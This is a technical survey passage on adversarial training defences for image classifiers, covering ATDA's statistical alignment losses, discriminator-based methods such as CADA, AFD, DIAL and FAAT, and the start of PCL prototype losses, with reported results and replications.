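Mądry and colleagues found that a network trained on FGSM images can overfit to them. FGSM changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount. If an image had only two pixels, the allowed changes would form a square, and FGSM could reach only its corners. A network can learn to handle the corners and still fail at other points in the square, which PGD can reach.

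Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, later gave the name catastrophic overfitting to FGSM training runs in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured how closely the loss gradients at neighbouring points agree in direction. When they trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM, this agreement fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single epoch (one pass through the training data). After that, the gradient at the clean image is a poor guide to the loss nearby, so a single step along it is a weak attack.

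Song and colleagues, writing before either paper, saw the problem as a shortage of samples. In their domain-adaptation view, FGSM supplies only a few special points from the domain of attacked images. The new-domain labels that are usually missing in domain adaptation are available here, because an attacked image of a ship is still an image of a ship, but the samples lack variety.

ATDA's penalties act only on clean and FGSM images. Its defence against PGD relies on the assumption, which the losses do not enforce, that a network that gives FGSM images the same logit statistics as clean ones will also do so for other attacked images.

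### Matching means and covariances

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a batch of clean images, $\mathcal{A}$ their attacked copies and $k$ the number of classes. Write $\mu_{\mathcal{D}}$ and $\mu_{\mathcal{A}}$ for the average logit vectors of the two groups, and $C_{\mathcal{D}}$ and $C_{\mathcal{A}}$ for the $k \times k$ covariance matrices of their logits. The two statistical penalties are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MMD}} = \frac{1}{k}\,\|\mu_{\mathcal{D}} - \mu_{\mathcal{A}}\|_1, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{k^2}\,\|C_{\mathcal{D}} - C_{\mathcal{A}}\|_1.$$

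The $\ell_1$ norm adds up absolute values, so each penalty is the average absolute difference between corresponding entries.

The names CORAL and MMD come from domain adaptation, but ATDA's losses differ from the originals. CORAL is short for correlation alignment, which *Deep CORAL* (Sun and Saenko, 2016) turned into a loss for deep networks. *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021) gives that loss as $\frac{1}{4d^2}\|C_S - C_T\|_F^2$, where $d$ is the number of features and $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the covariance matrices of the two domains. ATDA uses the absolute difference instead of the squared one, so the gradient doesn't shrink as the gap closes. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a family of distances that can compare the averages of many functions of the data. ATDA compares only the averages of the logits, so "mean gap" would be a more accurate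 name.

Matching the means is not enough, because an attack can change the logits without changing their average. For example, with two images from each of two classes, the clean logits might be (4, 0) for both images of class 1 and (0, 4) for both images of class 2. If an attack weakens these predictions to (3, 1) and (1, 3), the average logit vector stays at (2, 2), so the mean penalty is zero. The covariance matrix has entries of 4 and −4 for the clean images and 1 and −1 for the attacked ones, so every entry differs by 3 and the CORAL penalty is 3.

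These penalties are also less targeted than the KL term in TRADES. The gradient of the mean penalty with respect to a given logit is the same for every attacked image in the batch, whether or not the attack changed the prediction. As in ALP, the clean images get a gradient of equal size and opposite sign.

Song and colleagues justify the choice of statistics by assuming that the logits in each domain follow a multivariate normal distribution. A mean and a covariance matrix determine a normal distribution, so under that assumption matching both would match the distributions. But a good ten-class classifier tends to produce ten clusters of logits, which is far from normal. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) lists as a limitation that CORAL captures only second-order statistics, though it reports that the method worked fairly well in practice. Neither the mean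 nor the covariance would change if two classes swapped places, which is why ATDA adds a third penalty.

### The margin loss

The margin loss compares each image's logits with one centre per class. For an image with label $y$, it asks for a smaller distance to the centre $c_y$ than to any other centre:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \frac{1}{(k-1)(|\mathcal{D}|+|\mathcal{A}|)} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{A}} \; \sum_{j \neq y} \mathrm{softplus}\big(\|z(x) - c_y\|_1 - \|z(x) - c_j\|_1\big).$$

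The softplus function, $\ln(1+e^a)$, is close to zero for very negative $a$ and close to $a$ for large positive $a$. In the example above, suppose each centre is the average of its class's clean and attacked logits, which gives (3.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 3.5). An attacked image of class 1 at (3, 1) is at distance 1 from its own centre and 5 from the other, so its loss is $\mathrm{softplus}(-4) \approx 0.02$. If a stronger attack moved it to (1, 3), the distances would swap and the loss would be about 4.02.

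The centres do not learn by gradient descent. After each batch, every centre moves a little towards the current logits of its class:

$$c_j \leftarrow c_j - \alpha\,\frac{\sum_{x:\,y=j}\big(c_j - z(x)\big)}{1 + n_j},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of images of class $j$ in the batch, clean and attacked together, and $\alpha = 0.1$. This moves the centre a fraction $\alpha n_j/(1+n_j)$ of the way to the class average. On CIFAR-10, a batch of 32 clean images and 32 attacked ones has about six per class, so a centre covers roughly 9% of the distance each time. Because both domains feed the same centre, the loss draws clean and attacked images of a class towards a common point.

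### The full objective and the training loop

The complete loss adds the three penalties to the ordinary classification loss on both groups:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ATDA}} = \mathcal{L}_C(\mathcal{D}) + \mathcal{L}_C(\mathcal{A}) + \lambda\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{CORAL}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{MMD}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}\big).$$

$\mathcal{L}_C$ is the average cross-entropy, and Song and colleagues set $\lambda = 1/3$ in every experiment. For each batch, the trainer does the following:

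1. Make one FGSM copy of each clean image, using the class that the network currently predicts in place of the true label.
2. Compute the logits of the clean and attacked images.
3. Move the class centres.
4. Compute the full loss and update the weights.

Computing the perturbation from the predicted label prevents label leaking. A one-step perturbation computed from the true label can contain information about that label, which the network can learn to use instead of the image.

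A batch of 32 images is small for estimating a covariance matrix, which has 55 distinct entries on CIFAR-10 and 5,050 on CIFAR-100. But the adversarial images are perturbed copies of the same 32 images, so much of the sampling noise is common to both matrices and cancels in the difference.

### Results in the original paper

Song and colleagues compared ATDA with training on clean and FGSM images without the extra penalties. They used four datasets: Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their PGD attack used 20 steps, each one tenth of the perturbation budget.

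| Dataset (budget) | Training | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (0.1) | FGSM | 90.9 | 88.8 | 7.4 |
| | ATDA | 85.5 | 78.2 | 68.6 |
| SVHN (0.02) | FGSM | 86.6 | 52.1 | 44.4 |
| | ATDA | 82.9 | 57.2 | 53.2 |
| CIFAR-10 (4/255) | FGSM | 86.2 | 52.4 | 49.5 |
| | ATDA | 84.8 | 60.7 | 58.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (4/255) | FGSM | 58.7 | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| | ATDA | 61.6 | 29.3 | 26.2 |

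On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose by 8.6 points while clean accuracy fell by 1.4. On CIFAR-100, both rose. But against adversarial images crafted on a different network, ATDA only matched FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and was three to four points worse on SVHN.

Fashion-MNIST is the only dataset here on which plain FGSM training failed in the way ATDA was meant to prevent: accuracy was 88.8% under FGSM but 7.4% under PGD. The CIFAR tests used a perturbation budget of 4/255, half the usual one, and *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports that FGSM training with a step of 4/255 does not suffer catastrophic overfitting. The CIFAR results therefore show that ATDA improved on a defence that already worked, at a budget where one-step and many-step attacks do not differ much.

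The penalties changed the statistics they target. On Fashion-MNIST, the mean gap between clean and FGSM test images was 5.353 after FGSM training and 0.005 after ATDA. For PGD images, which were not used in training, it fell from 2.909 to 0.019. This is the best evidence in the paper that the alignment carries over to an unseen attack. But as with ALP's penalty, shrinking all the logits would also reduce the gap. The gap also doesn't track robustness closely. A provably robust training method with no alignment penalty had a gap of 0.101 under PGD, five times ATDA's, but its accuracy under that attack was 66.8%, close to ATDA's 68.6%.

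Song and colleagues also trained networks with only some of the penalties. Matching the means and covariances accounted for most of the improvement, and the full method was only slightly better than the version with just those penalties. The margin loss alone could also help, but not reliably across datasets.

### PATDA: the same losses with PGD training

Song and colleagues tested whether the penalties do more than make up for the narrowness of FGSM. Their variant, PATDA, keeps the ATDA losses but generates the attacked images with ten steps of PGD from a random start. If the penalties only compensated for FGSM, they should add little to training on PGD images.

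Compared with plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, PATDA raised accuracy under PGD from 53.0% to 60.2% and left clean accuracy at 83.4%. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy under PGD from 24.0% to 30.9% and clean accuracy from 55.4% to 59.4%. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under PGD fell from 76.5% to 75.5% and clean accuracy fell by two points. On SVHN, neither method converged. Both scored 19.6% on clean images and under every attack, as a network would if it gave the same answer for every image. Song and colleagues suggested that PGD training needs a network with more parameters.

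Taken at face value, the CIFAR-10 results put ATDA with one-step attacks at 58.1%, five points above plain PGD training, with a fraction of the computation.

### Independent tests

Three groups retrained ATDA as a baseline for their own methods: Liu and colleagues; Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adv-4-Adv*; and Levi, Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning*. They therefore had little reason to put much effort into tuning it. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

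| Test | Budget | Attack | FGSM training (%) | ATDA (%) | PGD training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 4/255 | PGD-20 | 49.5 | 58.1 | 53.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 4/255 | PGD-20 | 51.7 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | 8/255 | PGD-20 | not tested | 8.3 | 46.7 |
| Levi and colleagues | 0.031 | AutoAttack | not tested | 40.1 | 51.5 |

Zheng and colleagues ran the closest replication, using the original budgets and network designs. ATDA performed about as well as FGSM training on both CIFAR datasets. On SVHN it was still five points more accurate under PGD-20, but three points less accurate on clean images. The largest discrepancy from the original results was on Fashion-MNIST, where ATDA reached 16.5% instead of 68.6%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that differences in software, hyperparameters and data augmentation may be responsible. For example, they trained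 with a learning rate of 0.01, ten times the original.

They also added the ATDA losses to PGD training and found no gain in accuracy under PGD-20 on any of the four datasets. The two versions were level on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the losses reduced PGD-20 accuracy from 30.4% to 24.1%, though clean accuracy rose by three points. PGD training did converge on SVHN with the same network design, so a lack of parameters can't have prevented it from converging in the original experiment.

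ATDA failed when Liu and colleagues tested it at the usual budget of 8/255. Their ATDA network had 89.1% clean accuracy and 65.8% under FGSM, both well above the PGD-trained network's figures, but only 8.3% under PGD-20. It had overfitted to FGSM, which the penalties were supposed to prevent. Liu and colleagues call the original evaluation misleading because its budget was so small. They also plotted the features of a network trained with ATDA on MNIST. The features of FGSM images mixed with those of clean images from the same class, but those of images from an iterative attack formed a separate group, so in that network the alignment on FGSM did not carry over to the iterative attack.

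The same group found that ATDA depends heavily on the learning rate. On MNIST, cutting the rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 raised accuracy under FGSM from 96.4% to 98.0% but lowered accuracy under 30-step PGD from 54.8% to 1.2%. They argue that a smaller rate should minimise the loss at least as well, so the loss must permit networks with no resistance to PGD. A smaller rate does not always find a better minimum, but the result does show that a network can have a low ATDA loss and almost no robustness. When they added the penalties to training on an iterative attack, accuracy stayed flat or fell on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Under randomly started PGD, it fell most clearly once $\lambda$ reached 0.15, which is below the original setting of 1/3.

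Of these tests, only the one by Levi and colleagues used AutoAttack. With the large WRN-34-10 network, ATDA had 76.9% clean accuracy and 40.1% under AutoAttack, while standard adversarial training had 85.1% and 51.5%. TRADES reached 53.1% under AutoAttack. ATDA's accuracy under PGD-20 was 43.3%, only three points above its AutoAttack result, and TRADES showed a similar difference, so gradient masking probably doesn't explain ATDA's low score. Levi and colleagues say they applied common settings to all methods, including a ten-step training attack. Their version was therefore probably closer to PATDA, which would explain why it did not collapse as it did for Liu and colleagues.

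ATDA also trailed on attacks that none of the methods had trained on, although it was designed to generalise. When PGD limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation (to 0.5) instead of the largest pixel change, ATDA scored 66.3%, compared with 76.8% for standard adversarial training. Its one good result was on MNIST, where it scored 93.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 88.5% for standard adversarial training and 92.8% for TRADES.

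One-step training has since come much closer to what Song and colleagues were aiming for, but with other methods. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained more than twenty fast methods, not including ATDA, under identical conditions. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, plain FGSM training reached 37.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. NuAT, a one-step method that penalises inconsistent outputs, reached 50.1%. This was within half a point of PGD training with averaged weights and took about 40% of the time. LIET, which removes label information during training to prevent catastrophic overfitting, reached 50.0% in slightly less time.

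## How do CADA and related methods use a discriminator to align features?

In CADA, a domain discriminator learns to tell clean features from attacked ones, while the feature extractor learns to make them indistinguishable. ATDA matches only the means and covariances of the logits, but a discriminator can detect any difference between the two distributions that it is flexible enough to represent. The related methods AFD, DIAL and FAAT also use a discriminator. In their own papers, DIAL scored about a point higher than TRADES under AutoAttack, while AFD did better than TRADES under PGD but worse under AutoAttack.

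### From indistinguishable features to a bound on errors

The idea comes from domain adaptation, where a typical task is to train on labelled film reviews and then classify book reviews that have no labels. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, trained networks whose features do not reveal which kind of data they came from. They measured the gap between the two kinds with the H-divergence, which earlier theorists had defined. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a family of discriminators $D$ that output 1 for "clean" and 0 for "attacked", and let $h(x)$ be the penultimate features. Then

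$$d_{\mathcal{H}} = 2 \sup_{D \in \mathcal{H}} \Big| \Pr\big[D(h(x)) = 1\big] - \Pr\big[D(h(x')) = 1\big] \Big|.$$

Finding the best discriminator exactly is usually too hard, so one trains a discriminator, measures its error rate $e$ on fresh examples, and uses $2(1 - 2e)$ as an estimate. The estimate is 0 if the discriminator does no better than a coin toss and 2 if it is always right.

The divergence depends on the family of discriminators. Suppose there is a single feature, which is −1 or 1 (equally often) for clean images and 0 for attacked ones. A discriminator with one threshold misclassifies at least a quarter of the images, so the divergence is 1. Allowing two thresholds eliminates the errors and raises the divergence to 2. A low divergence therefore means that no discriminator in the family can separate the two groups well, and it implies identical distributions only if the family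 is rich enough.

The divergence matters because it appears in a bound on the error. Leaving out terms that shrink as the sample grows, the bound that Ganin and colleagues use is

$$\text{attacked error} \;\le\; \text{clean error} + d_{\mathcal{H}} + c,$$

where $c$ is the lowest total of clean and attacked error that any single classifier in the family can reach. Matching the distributions helps only if $c$ is small. It isn't if attacked frogs end up where the clean ships are and attacked ships where the clean frogs are. With equally many of each, the divergence is 0. The clean error can also be 0. But any classifier that is right about a clean image at some point in feature space is wrong about the attacked images there, so $c$ is 1 and the bound allows an attacked error of 100%.

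CADA and its relatives differ mainly in how they use the labels of the attacked images, which ordinary domain adaptation would not have.

Ganin and colleagues train the whole network together by placing a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the discriminator. The layer passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a negative number during backpropagation. Each update therefore improves the discriminator and also changes the features to make its task harder.

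### CADA's loss

The discriminator in CADA has four fully connected layers, and its hidden layers are as wide as the feature vector. It has two outputs, which share every layer except the last. The domain output $D$ has a target of 1 for clean images and 0 for attacked ones. The extra head $A$ predicts the class of attacked images. The domain loss is a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ \big(D(h(x_i)) - 1\big)^2 + D(h(x_i'))^2 \Big].$$

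With cross-entropy as the classification loss, the full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CADA}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ \underbrace{-\log p_{y_i}(x_i)}_{\text{main classifier, clean}} \; \underbrace{-\,\lambda_1 \log A_{y_i}(h(x_i'))}_{\text{extra head, attacked}} \Big] + \lambda_2\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}}.$$

Hou and colleagues set both weights to 0.5 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and raised $\lambda_2$ to 1 on CIFAR-100. They generated the attacked images with PGD during training. On CIFAR-10, the attack took ten steps of 0.003 with a perturbation budget of 0.031, so its total step length was just under the budget. In TRADES training, the attack's total step length was more than twice the budget.

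Attacked images influence the feature extractor through the discriminator and the extra head, but the final layer of the main classifier, the one used at test time, trains only on clean features. Hou and colleagues credit this arrangement for CADA's accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-100, CADA reached 67.8%, compared with 72.5% for ordinary training, while the other defences they tested fell more than 13 points below ordinary training. The drawback is that no term in the loss penalises disagreement between the main classifier and the extra head on attacked images.

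### Who minimises and who maximises

The CADA paper gives two conflicting descriptions of how the discriminator and feature extractor are trained. In its general formula, the discriminator minimises its own error and the feature extractor maximises it, as in the work of Ganin and colleagues. The paper reverses these roles for $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}}$ and the full objective, which the feature extractor minimises and the discriminator maximises. However, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}}$ is small when the discriminator is right, so maximising it trains the discriminator to be wrong.

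The reversed version would still align the features if the discriminator's output stays between 0 and 1. A discriminator that is wrong about every image separates the two groups as well as one that is always right. The discriminator's highest possible loss is 2 when the groups do not overlap and 1 when they coincide, so a feature extractor that minimises this maximum brings the groups together. If the output had no limits, the discriminator could raise the loss indefinitely, but Hou and colleagues describe the output as a probability, which would rule this out.

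In practice they avoid the problem by switching the domain labels, as people do when training a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. They don't list the steps, but the usual procedure would be:

1. Update the discriminator with a target of 1 for clean features and 0 for attacked ones.
2. Update the feature extractor with the targets swapped, leaving the discriminator unchanged.

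With swapped targets, both steps minimise a loss, and the feature extractor gets a larger gradient when the discriminator is accurate. Suppose the discriminator outputs 0.1 for an attacked image, whose correct target is 0. Maximising the squared error directly would give a gradient of size 0.2 with respect to that output. Minimising the squared error against the swapped target of 1 gives a gradient of size 1.8 and pushes the output in the same direction. The targets for clean images are swapped too, so CADA, like ALP, also pulls clean features towards attacked ones.

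### The ablation

Hou and colleagues also trained networks with only the domain loss and networks with only the extra head. In their bar charts for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each part alone improved robustness over ordinary training, and the full method was the most robust.

The success of the domain loss alone is more surprising, because the loss doesn't explicitly match attacked images of frogs with clean images of frogs. One likely explanation is that an attacked image starts out close to its original, so the easiest way for the network to merge the two distributions is to move each attacked image back near its original.

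The extra head alone did clearly worse under BIM (the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start), while the domain loss alone gave steadier results. From this, Hou and colleagues conclude that the domain loss carries robustness over to attacks not used in training. But BIM is an odd test of that, because they describe PGD as the stronger attack, and a network that resists PGD should normally resist BIM too. The drop may therefore reflect how they ran the two attacks.

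CADA outperforms ALP, TRADES and ATDA in the main comparison, but only under FGSM, BIM and PGD. The ablation also doesn't include a version that combines the domain loss with ordinary classification of attacked images, as one form of DIAL does.

### Three relatives

*Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues, 2021) introduces AFD. Levi and colleagues proposed DIAL (Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning) in the same paper that tested ATDA as a baseline. *Push Stricter to Decide Better* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2021) introduces FAAT (Feature Adaptive Adversarial Training). These three methods differ from CADA in what the discriminator predicts and in which images the main classifier trains on.

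| Method | Discriminator's task | Main classifier's loss on clean images | Main classifier's loss on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADA | Clean or attacked; an extra head classifies attacked images | Cross-entropy | None |
| AFD | Clean or attacked, given the true class | Cross-entropy | None |
| DIAL | Clean or attacked | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, or KL divergence from the clean prediction |
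| FAAT | Clean or attacked, and which class | None | Cross-entropy |

### AFD: a discriminator that knows the class

In AFD, the discriminator receives the true label along with the features. It therefore compares attacked frogs only with clean frogs, and swapping frogs and ships would no longer fool it. Its score $D$ is positive for "clean" and negative for "attacked". Averaged over a batch, the losses for the discriminator and the feature extractor are

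$$\mathcal{L}_D = \mathrm{softplus}\big(-D(h(x), y)\big) + \mathrm{softplus}\big(D(h(x'), y)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_F = \mathrm{softplus}\big(-D(h(x'), y)\big).$$

AFD makes three updates for each batch. The first lowers the cross-entropy on clean images, the second updates the discriminator to lower $\mathcal{L}_D$, and the third updates the feature extractor to lower $\mathcal{L}_F$. $\mathcal{L}_F$ contains only the attacked features, so it does not directly pull clean features towards attacked ones, whereas CADA's swapped targets do. Generating the attacked images takes most of the training time. An epoch of AFD took 31% longer than one of standard adversarial training and 4% longer than one of TRADES.

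Accuracy under attack depends on whether the discriminator receives the label and how many layers it has. On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3, *Adversarial Feature Desensitization* reports 97.0% accuracy under PGD for a three-layer discriminator that receives the label. Accuracy was 90.7% without the label, and 86.0% with the label but only one layer.

Bashivan and colleagues argue that AFD should generalise better than standard adversarial training because it minimises an upper bound on the true adversarial error, made up of the clean error, half a divergence and a constant. Standard adversarial training minimises a lower bound, since a PGD attack finds only an approximate worst case. The argument is weaker than it sounds because they estimate the divergence from the same approximate attack, using a discriminator that may miss some differences, so the estimate can also be too low.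 In addition, the constant, which plays the same role as $c$, is constant only while the features stay fixed, and training changes them.

There is some evidence that the divergence is informative. On CIFAR-10, the estimated divergence rose with the gap between attacked and clean error as the perturbation budget grew. A discriminator trained only on PGD images also predicted the gap for other kinds of attack. When a direct penalty on the distance between an image's clean and attacked features replaced the discriminator on MNIST, robust accuracy was only about 80%, and the robustness transferred poorly to other attacks.

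The main results on CIFAR-10 use a ResNet-18, a perturbation budget of 0.031 and a 20-step PGD attack. One version of AFD uses the losses above, and the other uses the Wasserstein GAN losses, which compare the discriminator's raw scores instead of passing them through a softplus.

| Training | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.92 | 40.07 | 36.14 |
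| TRADES | 81.94 | 53.30 | 43.48 |
| AFD, softplus | 86.82 | 44.35 | 34.46 |
| AFD, Wasserstein | 85.95 | 59.38 | 37.33 |

The Wasserstein version is six points more accurate than TRADES under PGD but six points less accurate under AutoAttack. AutoAttack made the network misclassify a further 22% of the test images, so PGD had greatly overestimated the network's robustness. AFD has the same clean accuracy as standard adversarial training and is about one point better under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, it reached 18.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 18.3% for standard adversarial training and 21.1% for TRADES.

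For each of nine attacks, Bashivan and colleagues also averaged accuracy over a range of budgets. On CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein version beat both baselines on every attack except AutoAttack. Under PGD with budgets up to 32/255, it averaged 56%, while TRADES averaged 32%. That 56% is only slightly below the Wasserstein version's 59% accuracy at the training budget of about 8/255. Such a slow decline as the budget grows resembles one of the warning signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues list.

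The formula for the Wasserstein version in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (AFD) seems to contain a misprint. It applies the feature extractor's loss to clean features, which would push clean and attacked features further apart. The intended loss presumably applies the same expression to attacked features. The same appendix shows that AFD compresses features more than TRADES does. On CIFAR-10, 12 principal components (independent directions of variation) explained 99% of the variance in AFD's features, compared with 70 for TRADES.

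### DIAL: a discriminator added to a standard loss

DIAL keeps a classification or consistency loss on attacked images in the main classifier and adds a plain two-way discriminator on the features:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DIAL}} = -\log p_y(x) + \lambda\, R(x, x') - r\,\big[\ell_{\text{dom}}(x) + \ell_{\text{dom}}(x')\big].$$

Here $\ell_{\text{dom}}$ is the discriminator's cross-entropy. $R$ is the cross-entropy on the attacked image in DIAL-CE, and the KL divergence between the attacked and clean predictions in DIAL-KL. The minus sign applies to the feature extractor, which receives the discriminator's gradient through a reversal layer. The discriminator still minimises its own loss. The weight $r$ grows from a small value during training, up to 4 for DIAL-KL and 2 for DIAL-CE on CIFAR-10.

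The discriminator isn't given the class, so by itself it wouldn't detect the swap of frogs and ships. $R$ would penalise the swap, because it compares the main classifier's prediction on each attacked image with the label or with the prediction on the clean image.

Without the discriminator, DIAL-KL has the same loss as TRADES, so comparing the two should show what the discriminator adds. Levi and colleagues report the results below, where AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) is an add-on that perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training.

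| Dataset | TRADES, clean (%) | DIAL-KL, clean (%) | TRADES, AutoAttack (%) | DIAL-KL, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.48 | 99.46 | 92.79 | 93.68 |
| SVHN | 90.35 | 90.66 | 49.50 | 51.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.92 | 85.25 | 53.08 | 53.75 |
| CIFAR-10, both with AWP | 85.36 | 85.91 | 56.17 | 56.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.24 | 58.47 | 24.92 | 25.87 |

The gains under AutoAttack are small (0.6 to 1.5 points) but appear in every row, and clean accuracy stays level or rises slightly. The standard deviation over three runs was below 0.2 points on SVHN and both CIFAR datasets.

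The CIFAR-10 comparison may be less controlled than it looks. The TRADES network's clean and PGD-20 accuracies almost exactly match the figures Zhang and colleagues published, which suggests that Levi and colleagues tested the original network instead of retraining it with their common settings. In that case, part of the difference could come from the training recipe. The SVHN and CIFAR-100 results are probably better evidence.

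On CIFAR-10, DIAL-CE had 89.6% clean accuracy, 4.5 points more than standard adversarial training, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was lower, at 49.9% compared with 51.5%. The formula Levi and colleagues give for DIAL-CE includes a loss on clean images, so removing the discriminator does not leave standard adversarial training, although they say it does. In their ablation, the discriminator added 1.8 points of clean accuracy and 2.5 points under PGD-20. Subtracting these gains leaves a network with about 87.8% clean and 51.8% PGD-20 accuracy, whereas their standard adversarial training had 85.1% and 56.3%. The discriminator therefore improved both, but training on clean images too accounts for much of DIAL-CE's gain in clean accuracy and all of its loss of robustness.

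### FAAT: predicting domain and class together

FAAT's discriminator has one output for every combination of domain and class, which makes 20 outputs on CIFAR-10, from "clean frog" to "attacked ship". Its designers use two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. The feature extractor learns to make an attacked frog look like a clean frog, and the main classifier trains on attacked images as in standard adversarial training. For one image, the loss is

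$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FAAT}} = -\log p_y(x') - \lambda \log P\big(\text{clean}, y \mid h(x')\big).$$

The second term splits into two parts:

$$-\log P(\text{clean}, y \mid h(x')) = -\log P(y \mid h(x')) \;-\; \log P(\text{clean} \mid y, h(x')).$$

The first part is a classification loss on the attacked image, much like that of CADA's extra head. The second penalises the image for not looking clean for its class, as the loss from AFD's discriminator does. Suppose the discriminator gives an attacked frog a probability of 0.6 for "attacked frog", 0.2 for "clean frog" and 0.2 for "clean ship". The term is then $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$, of which 0.22 comes from the class and 1.39 from the domain. With the same probabilities, a two-way discriminator would give "clean" a probability of 0.4, for a loss of 0.92. The network could reduce that loss equally well by making the frog look like a clean ship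 or a clean frog.

Yin and colleagues report that a discriminator that also predicts the class worked better than a two-way one. They give $\lambda$ as 0.015 in one place and 0.0015 in another, so anyone who reimplements FAAT will have to tune $\lambda$. Like AFD, FAAT adds little training time. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took about 17% longer than with standard adversarial training.

Some later work no longer tries to make all clean and adversarial features indistinguishable. *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) splits the representation into robust, non-robust and domain-specific features. The encoders for the first two are trained to fool the discriminator, while the domain-specific encoder is trained to help it. The domain-specific features can then hold the information that distinguishes attacked images from clean ones. *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations*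 (2024) still matches the clean and adversarial distributions as a whole, but it also uses an evolutionary search over features and penalises the input gradients.

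## How do PCL and contrastive methods separate the classes in feature space?

PCL uses its class prototypes to push the classes so far apart that an attack cannot move an image from one to another, rather than making attacked images resemble clean ones. However, a network can also increase the distances by multiplying all its features by a constant, which does nothing to stop an attacker. Later methods compare directions or probabilities instead of raw distances, and they apply the separation penalty to attacked images.

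### The prototype conformity loss

Let $h(x)$ be the features of an image with label $y$, and let $c_1, \dots, c_k$ be the prototypes of the $k$ classes. For one image, Mustafa and colleagues define the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PC}} = \|h(x)-c_y\|_2 \;-\; \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq y}\Big(\|h(x)-c_j\|_2 + \|c_y-c_j\|_2\Big).$$

The term before the sum pulls the image towards its own prototype. Inside the sum, $\|h(x)-c_j\|_2$ pushes the image away from the other prototypes, and $\|c_y-c_j\|_2$ pushes the prototypes away from each other. Gradient descent updates the prototypes along with the network's weights, whereas ATDA updates its class centres with a running average.

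Suppose there are two classes and a single feature, with prototypes at 0 and 10. A clean image of the first class at 1 has a loss of $1 - (9 + 10) = -18$. If an attack moves the image to 6, the loss rises to $6 - (4 + 10) = -8$. The image is now nearer to the wrong prototype, but its loss is still negative because the distance between the prototypes is also subtracted.

PCL keeps pushing the classes apart even after they are well separated, because the gradient of a distance has length 1 however large the distance is. ATDA's margin loss, by contrast, flattens out near zero as the classes separate.

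At test time, the network can assign an image to the nearest prototype or use an ordinary softmax layer. Mustafa and colleagues found the two equally good, which makes sense. Expanding the square gives

$$\|h(x)-c_j\|_2^2 = \|h(x)\|_2^2 - 2\,c_j\cdot h(x) + \|c_j\|_2^2,$$

and $\|h(x)\|_2^2$ is the same for every class. Choosing the nearest prototype is therefore the same as using a linear classifier with weights $c_j$ and biases $-\|c_j\|_2^2/2$, and a softmax layer can learn those weights and biases too.

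### Auxiliary branches and two-stage training

Mustafa and colleagues apply the loss at several depths. In their CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-110, they attach it after the third and fourth blocks of layers and at the last hidden layer, which has 1,024 features. At the two earlier points, an auxiliary branch averages each feature map over the image to give a short vector. The branch after the third block also has a fully connected layer with 512 outputs. Each branch has its own prototypes. With $h_l$ for the features at depth $l$, the total loss is

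$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y(x) + \sum_{l} \mathcal{L}_{\text{PC}}\big(h_l(x), y\big).$$

This is the version in the paper's algorithm. One of the paper's equations also adds a cross-entropy loss to every branch, so anyone reimplementing the method has to choose between the two versions.

Training has two stages. On CIFAR-10, the network trains for 200 epochs on cross-entropy alone, then for 300 epochs on the joint loss. Presumably the first stage sorts the features roughly by class, so that the prototypes can settle on those groups. The version with adversarial training also adds attacked images to the batch. FGSM or PGD generates these by perturbing images to increase the joint loss, with a perturbation budget drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.05.

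### The layer ablation

Mustafa and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on clean images only, applying the loss at different layers to see where it helps. They tested each network against perturbations of up to 0.03.

| Where PCL acts | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD, 10 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 90.80 | 21.40 | 0.01 |
| Layer 1 | 74.30 | 23.71 | 0.01 |
| Layer 3 | 88.75 | 33.74 | 10.47 |
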